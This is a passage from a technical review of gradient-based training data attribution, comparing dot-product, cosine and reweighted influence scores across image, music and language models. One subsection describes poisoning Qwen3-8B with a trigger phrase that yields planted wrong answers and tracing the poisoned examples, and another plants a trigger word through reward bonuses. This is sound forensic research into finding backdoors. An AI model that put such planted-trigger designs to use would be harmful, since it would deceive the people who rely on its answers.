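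They then took 500 training images with scores close to zero for one test image and recomputed the scores at the noise level that gave each image its longest gradient. Ranked by absolute score, the images rose by an average of 4,287 places out of 10,000. The ranking therefore depends heavily on the noise level, but the longer gradients may not have caused the whole rise. Because the images started near the bottom, they would have risen by almost 5,000 places on average if their new ranks had been random. Recomputing the scores at another random noise level would have been a useful control.

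Normalizing made the lists more varied. Xie and colleagues divided each gradient by its norm, including the query's gradient at each noise level, and counted the distinct images in the top-ten lists for 16 test images. The share of distinct images rose from 31% to 96% on celebrity photographs and from 73% to 86% on CIFAR-10. As with relative influence, this greater variety doesn't show that the listed images are relevant.

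A test with a known answer gives better evidence. Xie and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 5,000 CIFAR-10 aeroplanes and 200 handwritten zeros, then looked for the training images behind a given aeroplane. The unnormalized score often put zeros at the top and did worse than random selection. The zeros ranked most influential were those that training had used at or near the noise level where gradients were largest. After normalization, the top images were mostly aeroplanes.

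By contrast, Hammoudeh and Lowd's image classifier learned the zeros so easily that their gradients almost vanished. An image's gradient can therefore be unusually large in one kind of model and unusually small in another.

Xie and colleagues also ranked training images by their influence on themselves, a common way to find outliers, but this test did not reveal the problem. The zeros made up 88% of the top 200 without normalization and 84.5% with it, even though the unnormalized score was failing on aeroplanes.

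### Testing normalization by retraining

In *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) tested normalization by removing training images and retraining the model. Their method, TID, estimates how much removing a training image would change the way the model denoises a generated image. It compares the two images at the same noise levels and with the same random noise, and it normalizes the gradients separately for each image and layer. They argue that without this normalization, gradients from higher noise levels can dominate the total.

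To measure accuracy, they generated pictures, removed the top-ranked 2% of training images for each one, and retrained the model from scratch. They regenerated the pictures from the same initial noise and compared them with the originals using four measures of image similarity. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well these similarities distinguish the retrained model from one retrained after removing the same number of random images. A value of 0.5 means the method did no better than random removal, and 1 means perfect separation. TID averaged 0.835 on CIFAR-10, 0.889 on a collection of artworks (ArtBench-10) and 0.783 on captioned photographs (MS-COCO).

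They tested the effect of individual design choices only on CIFAR-10:

| Version of TID | Mean AUC | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.835 | – |
| Gradient magnitudes kept | 0.783 | −6.2% |
| Different random noise for each image | 0.758 | −9.2% |
| Term for the model's error on the training image added | 0.832 | −0.3% |

Keeping the magnitudes lowered the AUC by 0.052, or 6.2%, which is about 16% of its margin over random removal. The drop is about twice the standard error of the standard version's mean, which was 0.027 over six runs. Using the same noise for both images had a larger effect than normalizing.

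TID uses gradients of the network's output rather than its loss, so their lengths don't include the factor for the model's error. Adding an error term made almost no difference, but restoring the lengths of the output gradients did harm. So, at least in this model, the harmful differences in gradient size came from something other than high loss.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the harm came from noise levels, because restoring the magnitudes also brings back differences between images and between layers. Dividing all the gradients at a given noise level by the same number would isolate the effect of noise level.

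### How Adam changes the size of a training step

TracIn's formula assumes plain gradient descent, but most language models train with Adam or a similar optimizer, which adjusts the step for each parameter separately. Adam keeps a running average m of each parameter's recent gradients and a running average v of their squares. Leaving out some small corrections, its step is

change in a parameter = −η × m / √v

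Adam divides by the square root of v, which is roughly the usual size of that parameter's gradient, so it responds to how large a gradient is relative to that usual size. Suppose the usual sizes for two parameters are 10 and 0.1. Example A has the gradient (10, 0) and example B has the gradient (0, 0.2). A's gradient is 50 times as long, but dividing by the usual sizes gives (1, 0) for A and (0, 2) for B, so B moves the model twice as far.

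Adam doesn't remove the effect of size altogether. Nikdan and colleagues point out that a single gradient hardly changes v, because the newest square typically has a weight of only 0.001 to 0.005 in the average. If we treat v as fixed, doubling an example's gradient still doubles its contribution to the step. This fits Xia and colleagues' finding that the norm of Adam's update also falls rapidly with answer length.

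The approximation fails for extremely large gradients, which are the ones most likely to dominate a ranking. Suppose the newest square has a weight of 0.001 and a parameter's gradient is 100 times its usual size. Its square is 10,000 times the usual value, so v becomes about 11 times as large and √v about 3.3 times. The gradient then contributes about 30 times as much to the step as a usual one, instead of 100 times. With this weight, no gradient can contribute more than about 32 times the usual amount. Training normally averages the gradients of a whole batch before this calculation, so a single example would need an even larger gradient to come near the limit. The raised v also shrinks later steps for that parameter, and half of the increase remains after about 700 steps. Dot products of raw gradients don't account for the limited contribution or the smaller later steps.

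LESS accounts for Adam by replacing the training gradient with the update that Adam would make. It leaves the query's gradient unchanged, because the change in the query's loss is still its gradient multiplied by the movement of the parameters. The update also includes m, which mostly reflects earlier examples. In a dot product, this adds nearly the same amount to every example's score and barely affects the order. It matters more in a cosine, because an example with a tiny gradient gets an update that points almost entirely in the direction of earlier training. The first-order score that Nikdan and colleagues use leaves out this contribution from earlier examples.

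Correcting for Adam helped only slightly when Xia and colleagues compared three ways of representing a training example, after a trial run on all the data. Selection with Adam's updates gave an average of 50.5 on the three tests, compared with 49.7 for raw gradients and 46.0 for random selection. On TydiQA, raw gradients did slightly better (58.1 against 57.9). The third representation kept only the sign of each gradient entry, which approximates Adam's behaviour at the very start of training. It averaged 47.8, so discarding the size of every entry lost much of the benefit of using gradients.

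## How can one tell whether size is driving a ranking?

Loss, answer length and noise level can all make some training gradients much longer than others. That doesn't prove that length decides a particular ranking, because the gradients may differ even more in direction. Researchers use four checks:

- A norm-only control ranks the training examples by gradient norm, ignoring the query. If this ranking does as well in an evaluation as the real scores, the evaluation gives no evidence that those scores depend on the query.
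- The correlation between scores and norms shows whether examples with long gradients tend to score higher.
- The overlap between the top lists for different queries shows how often the same examples come up.
- Removing the top-ranked examples and retraining shows whether they affect the model.

An overlap between lists can have two causes. Averaged over many queries, the dot-product score of an example with gradient g is

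average score = g · q̄ = ‖g‖ × ‖q̄‖ × cos(g, q̄)

where q̄ is the average of the query gradients. Since ‖q̄‖ is the same for every training example, a long gradient and a gradient along the queries' shared direction can produce the same overlap.

The correlation check can miss an effect of size. Suppose two training gradients have norm 1 and two have norm 10, and each pair has cosines of 0.1 and −0.1 with the query. The scores are 0.1, −0.1, 1 and −1. Their correlation with the norm is zero, even though the two larger gradients rank first and last. Correlating the norm with the absolute scores would reveal the effect.

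Retraining measures an effect but doesn't show why an example ranked highly. Using it to test the role of size requires a comparison group chosen by norm alone.

### A norm-only control that matched the real scores

In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Amit Nautiyal planted a behaviour in a 1.5-billion-parameter language model and tested whether attribution methods could find the training data responsible. He used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which the model writes several responses to each prompt (here four) and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely.

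The planted behaviour was to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". The model first learned a tendency to do this from ordinary training on ten examples. Then, during the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement-learning steps, a response containing QZXBT had a 50% chance of being eligible for a bonus reward. An attribution method should find the responses that received the bonus.

Nautiyal measured precision by taking as many top-ranked responses as there were boosted ones and calculating what share of them had received the bonus. He trained the model three times with different random seeds:

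| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine or dot product | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| TracIn | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| Simplified version of TRAK | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
| Norm only | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

The norm-only ranking, which contains no information about QZXBT, beat all of the methods on two of the three seeds. Without this control, a precision more than four times chance would look like good evidence that the methods had traced the behaviour.

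The norm does well here because of how GRPO turns rewards into updates. It converts each reward into an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that response:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If all four responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, and in Nautiyal's version of GRPO the group contributes nothing to the gradient. If one response receives a bonus of 8, its advantage becomes about 1.73 and the others' about −0.58. A bonus of 1 would give the same advantages, so the size of the bonus makes no difference, but adding one gives the group a gradient. A step's gradient therefore tends to be larger when more of its groups have varying rewards, and the bonus created such variation in the early steps.

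To test whether the methods could do more than find these steps, Nautiyal restricted the evaluation to early steps with a nonzero gradient. Every method's precision was within about 0.03 of chance, which was 0.472, 0.468 and 0.432 on the three seeds. The methods had found the steps that trained the model, but not the responses that taught the behaviour. They could hardly have done better, because he had recorded only one gradient per step, so all the responses in a step shared the same score.

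### Why the cosine made no difference

The cosine and the dot product had the same precision to three decimal places on every seed. If long gradients were distorting the ranking, the cosine should have had higher precision, because it divides by the norm.

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* doesn't explain this, but the design suggests a reason. The useful distinction was between steps with a nonzero gradient and steps with a zero gradient. A zero gradient has a dot product of zero with any query, and normalizing can't give it a direction. Among the early steps with a nonzero gradient, precision stayed near chance no matter how a method ordered them.

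The cosine does not depend on the lengths of nonzero gradients, so differences in length can't explain its precision. The norm and the cosine probably both reflected whether a step had trained the model. A successful norm-only control shows that a score can pass the evaluation without using the query, but it doesn't show that the targeted score passed because of the norm.

Nautiyal also computed a separate gradient for each response. Since the training logs did not contain the text, he generated new responses from a model saved at step 100 of each run. He measured how reliably each score ranked responses containing QZXBT above others in the same group, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. By step 100, 82–93% of responses contained QZXBT, so the model gave low probabilities to those without it. He therefore adjusted the results for fluency, the average log-probability of a response's tokens.

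| Score, adjusted for fluency | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction (cosine) | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| Norm only | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |

Neither score was consistently better. With a second batch of responses from the seed 1 model, the direction score fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which was not clearly above chance. The adjustment also mattered, because before it was applied, fluency alone scored 0.724 on seed 2, slightly above the norm's 0.721. An evaluation like this therefore needs to control for both probability and norm, since either could explain an apparent success.

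The gradient's direction did contain some information about the behaviour. When Nautiyal took the gradient of the QZXBT tokens alone, its cosine with a query gradient built from real responses was 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30 on the three seeds. In the gradient of a whole response, the other tokens mostly obscured this signal.

The planted cause probably did produce the behaviour. In an earlier, closely matched setup, removing the boosted responses and retraining reduced the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points, while removing the same number of other responses had no effect. But the study covers only one small model, one training algorithm and one made-up word. The link between norm and bonus also depends on GRPO dividing by the standard deviation, and on the bonus making the rewards vary. Other behaviours might not affect the norm in this way.

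### Global influence without long gradients

Han and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their music models, where switching to the cosine hardly changed the share of global influence. To find out where this influence came from, they compared each training segment's global influence with its gradient norm and with its alignment, the cosine between its gradient and the average direction of the generated pieces' gradients. These are the results for InspireMusic-Base, a model with 500 million parameters:

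| Score | Global influence, share of variation | Rank correlation with norm | Rank correlation with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 36.0% | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Gradient cosine | 35.9% | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| TracIn | 45.4% | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| LoGra (approximate influence function) | 13.2% | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| TRAK | 4.2% | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| TRAK, stronger reweighting | 1.9% | 0.05 | 0.38 |

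Across all four models, the correlation with the norm never exceeded 0.18 in absolute value, except for TracIn in the two InspireMusic models, where it was about 0.3. Even in those two models, TracIn's global influence correlated much more strongly with alignment than with the norm.

Some of these correlations follow from the formulas. A segment's average cosine score is its alignment multiplied by a constant, apart from a rescaling of each piece's scores, so the correlation of 1.00 is expected. Han and colleagues say that the dot product's correlation also largely follows from its definition, and they rely on the weak correlation with the norm instead. But the average dot product includes the training gradient's norm as a factor, and a wide enough spread of norms would have changed the ranking, so its near-perfect agreement with alignment is somewhat informative.

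The cosine row shows that global influence has the same correlation with the norm, 0.14, under the cosine as under the dot product, even though the cosine doesn't use the norm. Longer gradients in this model must therefore be slightly better aligned with the shared direction. A modest correlation between score and norm is thus not enough to show that the norm raised the score.

The gradients of the generated pieces partly share a direction. When each gradient is scaled to length 1, the average of all 480 has a length between 0.19 and 0.29, depending on the model. If the directions were unrelated, the length would be about 1/√480, or 0.05.

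The norm may have had a weak effect because every training segment lasted ten seconds. Each segment became the same number of audio tokens, 750 for InspireMusic and four streams of 500 for MusicGen, so differences in length could not make some gradients larger than others. Han and colleagues did not test clips of different lengths, so this explanation is an inference. The effect might be stronger in a collection that mixed short jingles with whole symphonies.

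### How TRAK reduces a shared direction

TRAK reduced global influence far more than the cosine did. It compresses the gradients by random projection and then reweights their dot product, roughly as follows:

score = q · (GᵀG + λI)⁻¹ g

Each row of G is one compressed training gradient, and I is the identity matrix. GᵀG is large in directions where many training gradients have large components, so multiplying by the inverse shrinks components in those directions. A smaller constant λ makes this reweighting stronger.

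A small example shows why this works where normalization doesn't. Two queries have the gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1), which share the first direction and differ in the second. Three training gradients all have length 1, so the dot product and the cosine rank them identically. The last two columns show the dot products after dividing the contribution of the shared direction by 9.

| Training gradient | Query (3, 1) | Query (3, −1) | Query (3, 1), reweighted | Query (3, −1), reweighted |
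|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 2.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| (0.6, −0.8) | 1.0 | 2.6 | −0.6 | 1.0 |

Before reweighting, the example that lies along the shared direction ranks first for both queries, even though its gradient is no larger than the others'. Afterwards, each query has a different example at the top.

In the music models, the global share was between 10.6% and 40.3% with the dot product, and TRAK reduced it to between 2.3% and 4.2%. TRAK calculates its weights from training gradients only, so it presumably works here because the generated pieces' gradients share directions with those of the training music. Another part of the scores was shared only within groups of generated pieces. These groups had little to do with genre, so even after global influence is removed, two lists may overlap for reasons that are hard to identify.

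### What removing examples can show

Han and colleagues found that removing the 3,000 most globally influential segments before retraining did more harm than removing 3,000 random ones, which suggests that this influence is real. When they chose the segments by dot product, the typical probability of a token in the generated pieces was 0.09% to 1.5% lower than after random removal, depending on the model. These effects are small, but they were in the same direction for every retraining seed.

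Segments chosen by TRAK's global scores had a larger effect in all four models, lowering the probability by 0.24% to 1.9%. TRAK was better at finding segments with a broad effect even though global influence is a much smaller part of its scores. The share of score variation that comes from global influence is therefore a poor guide to how strongly the segments affect the model.

The test doesn't settle the role of size, because it had no comparison group of the 3,000 segments with the longest gradients. If removing those segments had done as much damage, the gradient norm would have been a good guide to broad influence, despite its weak correlation with the scores.

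A failed removal test can be just as ambiguous. Sindlinger and colleagues note that leave-one-out results are very sensitive to randomness in retraining and can miss group effects, which is a reason to remove many examples at once. The score and the test may also measure different things. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) compared the estimated effects of one more training step with those of fully re-optimizing the model. On two image datasets, the Kendall rank correlations between the two were only 0.04 and 0.06, while those between one step and five steps were 0.96 and 0.97. A dot-product ranking could therefore predict the effects of the next training step well and still fail a retraining test, even if gradient norms caused no problem.

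A fair test also has to measure the output that the score was computed for. In the same experiments, rankings by the effect on the query's loss and by the effect on its logit had correlations of only 0.41 and 0.50.

### Overlap that survives normalization

Shared directions also affect the selection of training data for language models. *DeGMatch* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used several methods to choose 10,000 of 93,733 worked solutions for each of five mathematics tests. One method, LESS, compares gradients by cosine. Its selections for any two tests shared roughly 7,800 solutions on average, whereas random selections would share about 1,070.

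All five tests involve mathematics, so some overlap is reasonable. To find out how much the target mattered, Lee and colleagues ranked 30,000 candidates by their cosine with reference solutions for one test, the AIME. They then replaced the reference solutions with solutions to other problems, matched for length and loss, and ranked the candidates again. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.86, but they should have differed considerably if the ranking depended mainly on what the AIME requires.

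They traced this to a few directions in which the candidates' gradients vary most, known as principal components:

| Change to the gradients | Correlation between AIME and matched rankings |
|---|---|
| None | 0.86 |
| Average gradient subtracted | 0.87 |
| Average subtracted, 50 random directions removed | about 0.87 |
| Average subtracted, top 50 components removed | 0.28 |

A candidate's position along the largest component had a rank correlation of 0.86, ignoring sign, with its gradient norm. Part of this correlation is expected, because a longer gradient tends to lie further along any component it points towards. But it also suggests that long and short gradients point in different directions. Dividing by the norm makes them equally long but does not remove that difference.

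To correct the scores for size, Lee and colleagues used linear regression to remove the part of each score that solution length, loss and gradient norm could predict. The correlation between the AIME and matched rankings fell only from 0.86 to 0.79, so the shared directions must contain more than these three measurements capture.

Longer solutions seem to strengthen the shared direction. When Lee and colleagues cut the same solutions to 256 tokens, the average direction accounted for 3% of the gradients' squared norm. This rose to 17% at 1,024 tokens, 42% at 4,096 and 46% for the full solutions. The pattern fits averaging over tokens, which makes the gradients of long answers smaller but more similar in direction.

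Less overlap doesn't necessarily mean a better selection. TAROT had the least overlap of the methods compared, but models trained on its selections averaged 57.1 on the mathematics tests, below the 58.7 from choosing the longest solutions. In a smaller experiment with 3,000 solutions, random selection averaged 41.4 and choosing candidates by the cosine of their raw gradients averaged 44.9. Removing the shared directions raised the average to 45.9, and also favouring larger remaining gradients raised it to 46.5. These last two gains are small, given sampling errors of about one point on each of the four tests.

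### Similar answers to different questions

A shared answer format can give gradients a common direction. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* separated format from task by rewriting questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats. The formats fell into three classes: true/false or yes/no, multiple choice with four options, and JSON, a structured data format. The same arithmetic problem could appear as a multiple-choice question or as a statement to judge true or false.

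The experiment measured the average cosine between gradients from each pair of datasets. Noise in the gradients lowers this average, so the experiment corrected for it by dividing by the square root of the product of the average cosines within each dataset. For example, if the average cosine is 0.25 within each dataset and 0.10 between them, the corrected value is 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.40.

The corrected cosine was about 0.4 for different benchmarks in the same format class, but near zero for the same benchmark in different format classes. This pattern held in eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters.

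Gradient size can't explain this, because the cosine doesn't depend on it. Answer length is also unlikely to explain all of it, since true/false and multiple-choice answers showed almost no alignment even though "True" and "B" are both very short. When the target was the multiple-choice test MMLU, examples answered with a single option letter were 3.7 times as common in LESS's published selections as in the full collection.

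The experiment covered only English question answering, with JSON as the only format in its class. Matching the format may also be useful, because a model being trained for a multiple-choice test needs to answer with a letter. But a user who wants to know where the model learned a fact could get a list of unrelated multiple-choice questions, and normalizing the gradients wouldn't reveal the problem.

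Comparing two versions of the query can reduce such shared influences. Sindlinger and colleagues subtract a training example's score for an incorrect sentence from its score for a nearly identical correct one. With dot products, this gives g · (q − q′), where g is the training gradient and q and q′ are the query gradients for the correct and incorrect sentences. Anything the two query gradients have in common cancels, but the norm of g still multiplies the difference, so this correction also needs normalization.

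### Changing the norms and keeping the directions

The most direct way to separate size from direction is to rank the same examples for the same query by dot product and by cosine. Only the norms differ between the two rankings, so they must be responsible for any example that enters or leaves the top of the list. The norm-only control answers a different question, namely whether size alone could produce the success seen in an evaluation. The two belong together:

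| Norm-only control | Dot product compared with cosine | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Does as well as the dot product | Cosine gives different top examples | Size drives the dot-product ranking |
| Does as well as the dot product | Cosine does equally well | Norm and direction both reflect something else, as in the GRPO experiment |
| Does no better than chance | Cosine gives the same overlapping lists | The queries share a direction |

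Han and colleagues' results fit the last row best, although they did not run a norm-only control. They also compared overall shares of global influence instead of individual lists, so longer gradients may have moved some segments up the list for one piece and down the list for another, with the changes canceling in the averages.

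## When is a large score the right answer?

When the dot product and the cosine rank different examples first, the difference comes from the gradient norms, but that doesn't settle which ranking is right. The argument for keeping the norm is that it helps predict the effect of removing an example. According to the influence-function formula, if two gradients point the same way and one is twice as long, removing the example with the longer gradient changes the query's loss by twice as much. The cosine is the same for both examples, so it doesn't reflect this difference. In Barshan and colleagues' leave-one-out test, removing the examples that ordinary influence ranked first moved the parameters about ten times as far as removing those that relative influence ranked first.

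### An example's influence on itself

Self-influence is the score a training example gets when it is also the query. In TracIn, it is the squared gradient norm summed over checkpoints:

TracIn(z, z) = Σₖ ηₖ ‖∇L(z, θₖ)‖²

Self-influence estimates how much training on an example z lowered the loss on z itself. The gradient's size can't be a confound here because it is the whole score. Dividing by the norms would give every example the same score, because every vector has a cosine of 1 with itself.

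Mislabelled examples tend to have high self-influence. If a photo of a dog is labelled "cat", the correctly labelled dog photos push the network towards "dog", and only the mislabelled photo's own gradient pushes it towards "cat". *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) contrasts such examples with clean ones, whose labels the rest of the data supports.

Pruthi and colleagues tested this in 2020 by changing 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, replacing each with the wrong class that a properly trained network rated most likely. A network trained on the altered data fitted 99.6% of its labels, but its test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 87.0%. They then ranked the training images by self-influence. The first 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for influence functions and representer points, and 20% expected from a random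 order. Correcting the labels TracIn found also improved test accuracy more than correcting those the other methods found. TracIn also did best on MNIST. *f-INE* (2025) mislabelled 20% of MNIST and found that TracIn did as well as the paper's new method, which beat influence functions by about 4% and TRAK by about 14%.

### After the network has fitted the wrong labels

Self-influence works less well if only the finished model is available. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained two kinds of image network on 11 sets of noisy labels until the networks had fitted almost all the wrong labels. The AUC in the table is the chance that a wrong label scores higher than a right one. The noisiest human labels come from a version of CIFAR-10 in which annotators got 40% wrong.

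| Score | AUC, noisiest human labels (one network) | Mean AUC, all 22 settings |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, final model | 0.757 | 0.838 |
| Self-influence, final model | 0.747 | 0.827 |
| Self-influence summed over five checkpoints | 0.934 | 0.935 |
| Gradient pattern without size, final model | 0.965 | 0.949 |

The reason is the error factor that also causes the low-loss penalty. If p is the probability that the network gives to an example's label, then

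∇L = −(1 − p) × ∇φ

where φ is the gap between that label's logit and a weighted average of the other logits, with the weights held fixed. If p rises from 0.1 to 0.999 as the network fits a wrong label, the first factor shrinks 900-fold. The direction of ∇φ is unaffected by this factor, and Li and colleagues use it to find the errors. They take the absolute value of each gradient entry, divide by the sum, and compare the resulting pattern with the average pattern for each class. They then relabel the example as the closest other class and check whether its pattern fits better.

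Leaving out the division lowered the AUC on the noisiest labels from 0.965 to 0.784. An example's own norm can't explain this drop if the comparison still used cosine similarity. More likely, a few long gradients dominated the class averages.

A large gradient is a good sign of a wrong label only until the network has fitted that label. Even before that, self-influence may add little information beyond the loss itself. In seven of eight settings that Li and colleagues compared, the loss after two passes through the data separated wrong labels from right ones better than TracIn did.

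Real errors in text can be harder to find than artificial ones. In *Make Every Example Count*, Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova (2023) shuffled 10% of the answers in a collection of search questions and ranked the examples by self-influence. The top 30% of the ranking contained 94% of the shuffled answers. But among 205 questions that experts had checked, none of those with a wrong answer was in the top 20%, and most of them had low or middling scores.

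Removing the examples with the highest self-influence did not always help. For a translation model trained on very noisy web text, keeping only the 10% of examples with the lowest self-influence raised the BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, from 21.4 to 30.5. But on a carefully written set of trivia questions, removing the 10% with the highest self-influence lowered the F1 score from 80.2 to 77.0. Bejan and colleagues point out that some outliers are rare but useful examples that a model benefits from memorising.

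### Three choices behind every influence score

Influence methods often disagree, and researchers usually blame approximation error. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* argues that a more basic reason is that the methods answer different "what if" questions. Each question involves three choices:

- The behaviour is the quantity whose change is of interest, such as the query's loss or the logit of its correct answer.
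- The intervention is what happens to the training example, such as removing it or giving it more weight.
- The training process is how the model responds, for example by taking one more step or by retraining from scratch.

| Method | Behaviour | Intervention | Training process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | Query loss | Extra weight | One step |
| TracIn | Query loss | Extra weight | Steps added up over checkpoints |
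| Influence function | Query loss | Tiny extra weight | Re-optimizing near the final parameters |
| Leave-one-out retraining | Any | Removal | Retraining |

Normalized scores fit the paper's scheme as a different intervention, though its table has no row for them. The dot product corresponds to giving every example the same extra weight, so an example with a larger gradient produces a larger step. Gradient cosine corresponds to taking a step of the same length for every example, and relative influence to setting the same limit on how far each example may change the model. Whether to keep the norm therefore depends on which intervention one is asking about. The same is true for neurons. In LLaMA2, setting a massive activation to zero and setting it to its mean gave opposite results, and both were correct.

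The choice of intervention matters even without approximation error. When the study calculated exact effects in a logistic regression model of clothing images, the rankings by removal and by extra weight had a Kendall correlation of 0.98 when the extra weight was tiny, but 0.77 when it was 10,000 times larger.

### Finding wrong labels with a trusted set

The study then looked for wrong labels in 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, 20% of which were randomly mislabeled. It ranked each training image by its estimated harm to 5,000 other images with verified labels, rather than by self-influence. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) similarly found flipped labels in MNIST and in chest X-rays by their average effect on misclassified test images.

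The numbers below are areas under the precision-recall curve, where a random ordering scores about 0.20. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes.

| Method | Loss on trusted images | Logit of correct class | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.401 | 0.345 | 0.402 |
| TracIn | 0.349 | 0.602 | 0.468 |
| Influence function | 0.535 | 0.421 | 0.587 |

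TracIn was the worst of the three methods when it used the loss and the best when it used the logit. Removing the top 10% of its list and retraining raised test accuracy by 3.2 points with the logit and 1.1 points with the loss. Removing random images lowered it by 1.7 points.

Gradient size may be part of the reason. The loss gradient of a trusted image includes the factor 1 − p, so the trusted images that the network gets wrong dominate the total. The logit's gradient doesn't have this factor. But gradient size can't explain everything, because the influence function did worse with the logit than with the loss.

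### Tracing a backdoor in a language model

A similar experiment with Qwen3-8B, an open language model, included a ranking by gradient norm alone. The training data contained 5,000 science questions. In 500 poisoned examples, a trigger phrase appeared in a harmful context and the answer was wrong. Another 500 had the trigger in a harmless context and kept the right answer. After fine-tuning, the model gave the planted wrong answer to 80.9% of new questions with the trigger in a harmful context. The experiment then tested how well each method found the 500 poisoned examples.

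| Ranking | Area under precision-recall curve | Attack success after removing top 500 and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.105 | 80.9% |
| Gradient norm alone | 0.115 | 80.8% |
| Gradient dot product, answer logit | 0.221 | 79.5% |
| TracIn, response loss | 0.481 | 56.3% |
| TracIn, answer logit | 0.872 | 5.3% |
| The poisoned examples themselves | 1 | 5.0% |

The gradient norm alone did barely better than chance, and removing the 500 examples with the longest gradients left the attack intact. TracIn's success therefore can't come from gradient size alone. The dot product uses only the final model, so most of TracIn's advantage over it came from the earlier stages of training. The wrong labels in Li and colleagues' study were also easier to find at those stages.

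The best behaviour depends on what one is looking for. In another test, some examples had wrong answers and others had irrelevant explanations. The answer's logit or margin worked best for finding the wrong answers, while the loss on the explanation worked better for finding the irrelevant explanations.

### One example, ranked first and ranked low

Suppose a classifier's training set includes a photo of a dog mislabelled "cat", with an error of 0.9, and an ordinary photo of a cat, with an error of 0.1. The query is another photo of a cat. As in the earlier logistic regression example, all inputs have a norm of 1. The query has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the mislabelled dog and 0.9 with the ordinary cat. The scores are for a single training step and leave out factors common to both photos.

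| Question | Behaviour | Intervention | Mislabelled dog | Ordinary cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which labels need checking? | Example's own loss | Equal extra weight | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Which example affects this prediction most? | Query's loss | Equal extra weight | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Which example is a similar case? | Query's loss | Step of equal length | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The dog ranks first for someone debugging the dataset, but below every cat photo with a cosine above 0.3 for someone who wants to see a similar case. The search for a similar case causes arguments because people may call its result an "explanation" too.

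Pruthi and colleagues treated the two purposes differently in the same paper. They used large gradients to find wrong labels, but to explain how a text classifier handled an article about the Spanish politician Manuel Azaña, they first removed all misclassified training examples, which tend to appear in the lists for many queries. Of the remaining articles, those that counted most against the prediction were about artists with links to politics, such as a Polish poet who was also a politician. This revealed an overlap between the two categories that the misclassified examples might have hidden.

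### What happens when explanations leave out outliers

Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* that removing high-loss examples can make an explanation less faithful. They compared TracIn, influence functions, relative influence and datamodels. The datamodels method trains many models on random subsets of the data and measures how each example's presence changes a prediction.

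On photos of dogs and fish, they measured how similar the selected training images were to the query and how much the lists for two queries overlapped. For a third measure, correctness, they planted rules in a collection of text messages, such as "all French messages are spam", along with some messages that broke the rules. When the query was a French message, for instance, correctness was the share of selected examples that were also French. These are the results for lists of ten examples:

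| Method | Similarity to query | Overlap between lists | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| Datamodels | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Relative influence | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

Relative influence found the most similar images and the most varied lists, but it missed most of the messages that followed or broke the rules. Nematov and colleagues attribute these misses to the messages' high losses, especially for those that broke the rules. They conclude that outliers can help explain ambiguous queries and that a method should not suppress them automatically.

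High loss alone could explain the correctness result. If the planted messages have high losses, a method that returned the same high-loss messages for every query would also score well. The study doesn't report how often the planted messages appeared for queries unrelated to the rules, and it has no norm-only control. The similarity measure has the opposite bias, because a plain search for similar images would score best on it.

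The datamodels result is better evidence that outliers matter. Datamodels use no gradients, yet the images they selected most often were also ambiguous and had high losses. Large gradients can't explain those selections, so some outliers probably do have a broad effect, as the globally influential music segments did.

### Is the norm a nuisance or part of the effect?

Researchers who treat the norm as a nuisance want training examples that match the query. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* also highlights the regions of a training image that make it count as helpful or harmful, which is useful only if the image means something to the viewer. The reasoning is less clear in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026), which asks whether a model's stated confidence depends more on training texts about the subject or on texts about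 confidence. It uses the cosine to reduce the effect of gradient magnitude, but if one group of texts has longer gradients and did change the model more, the cosine would hide part of the answer.

One argument for treating the gradient norm as part of an example's effect comes from metagradients, which are derivatives taken through the entire training process. A metagradient measures how a query's result would change if one training example had slightly more weight. It doesn't divide by the gradient norm, so a large gradient counts to the extent that the optimizer's updates reflected its size. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) reports that MAGIC, a method based on metagradients, predicts the effects of removing data almost perfectly.

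The ordinary dot product can still be wrong. In *MathaMAGICal* (2026), it ranked arithmetic texts as helpful and web text as harmful, which looked plausible, but its scores didn't match the results of retraining. Metagradients over short stretches of training correlated with those results at 0.990 to 0.994. Over the full 30,518 steps they failed, because their norm grew by about 0.4–0.5% per step until many scores were too large for the computer to represent. Clipping the metagradients kept the scores finite, but the correlations were then only 0.217 and 0.168.

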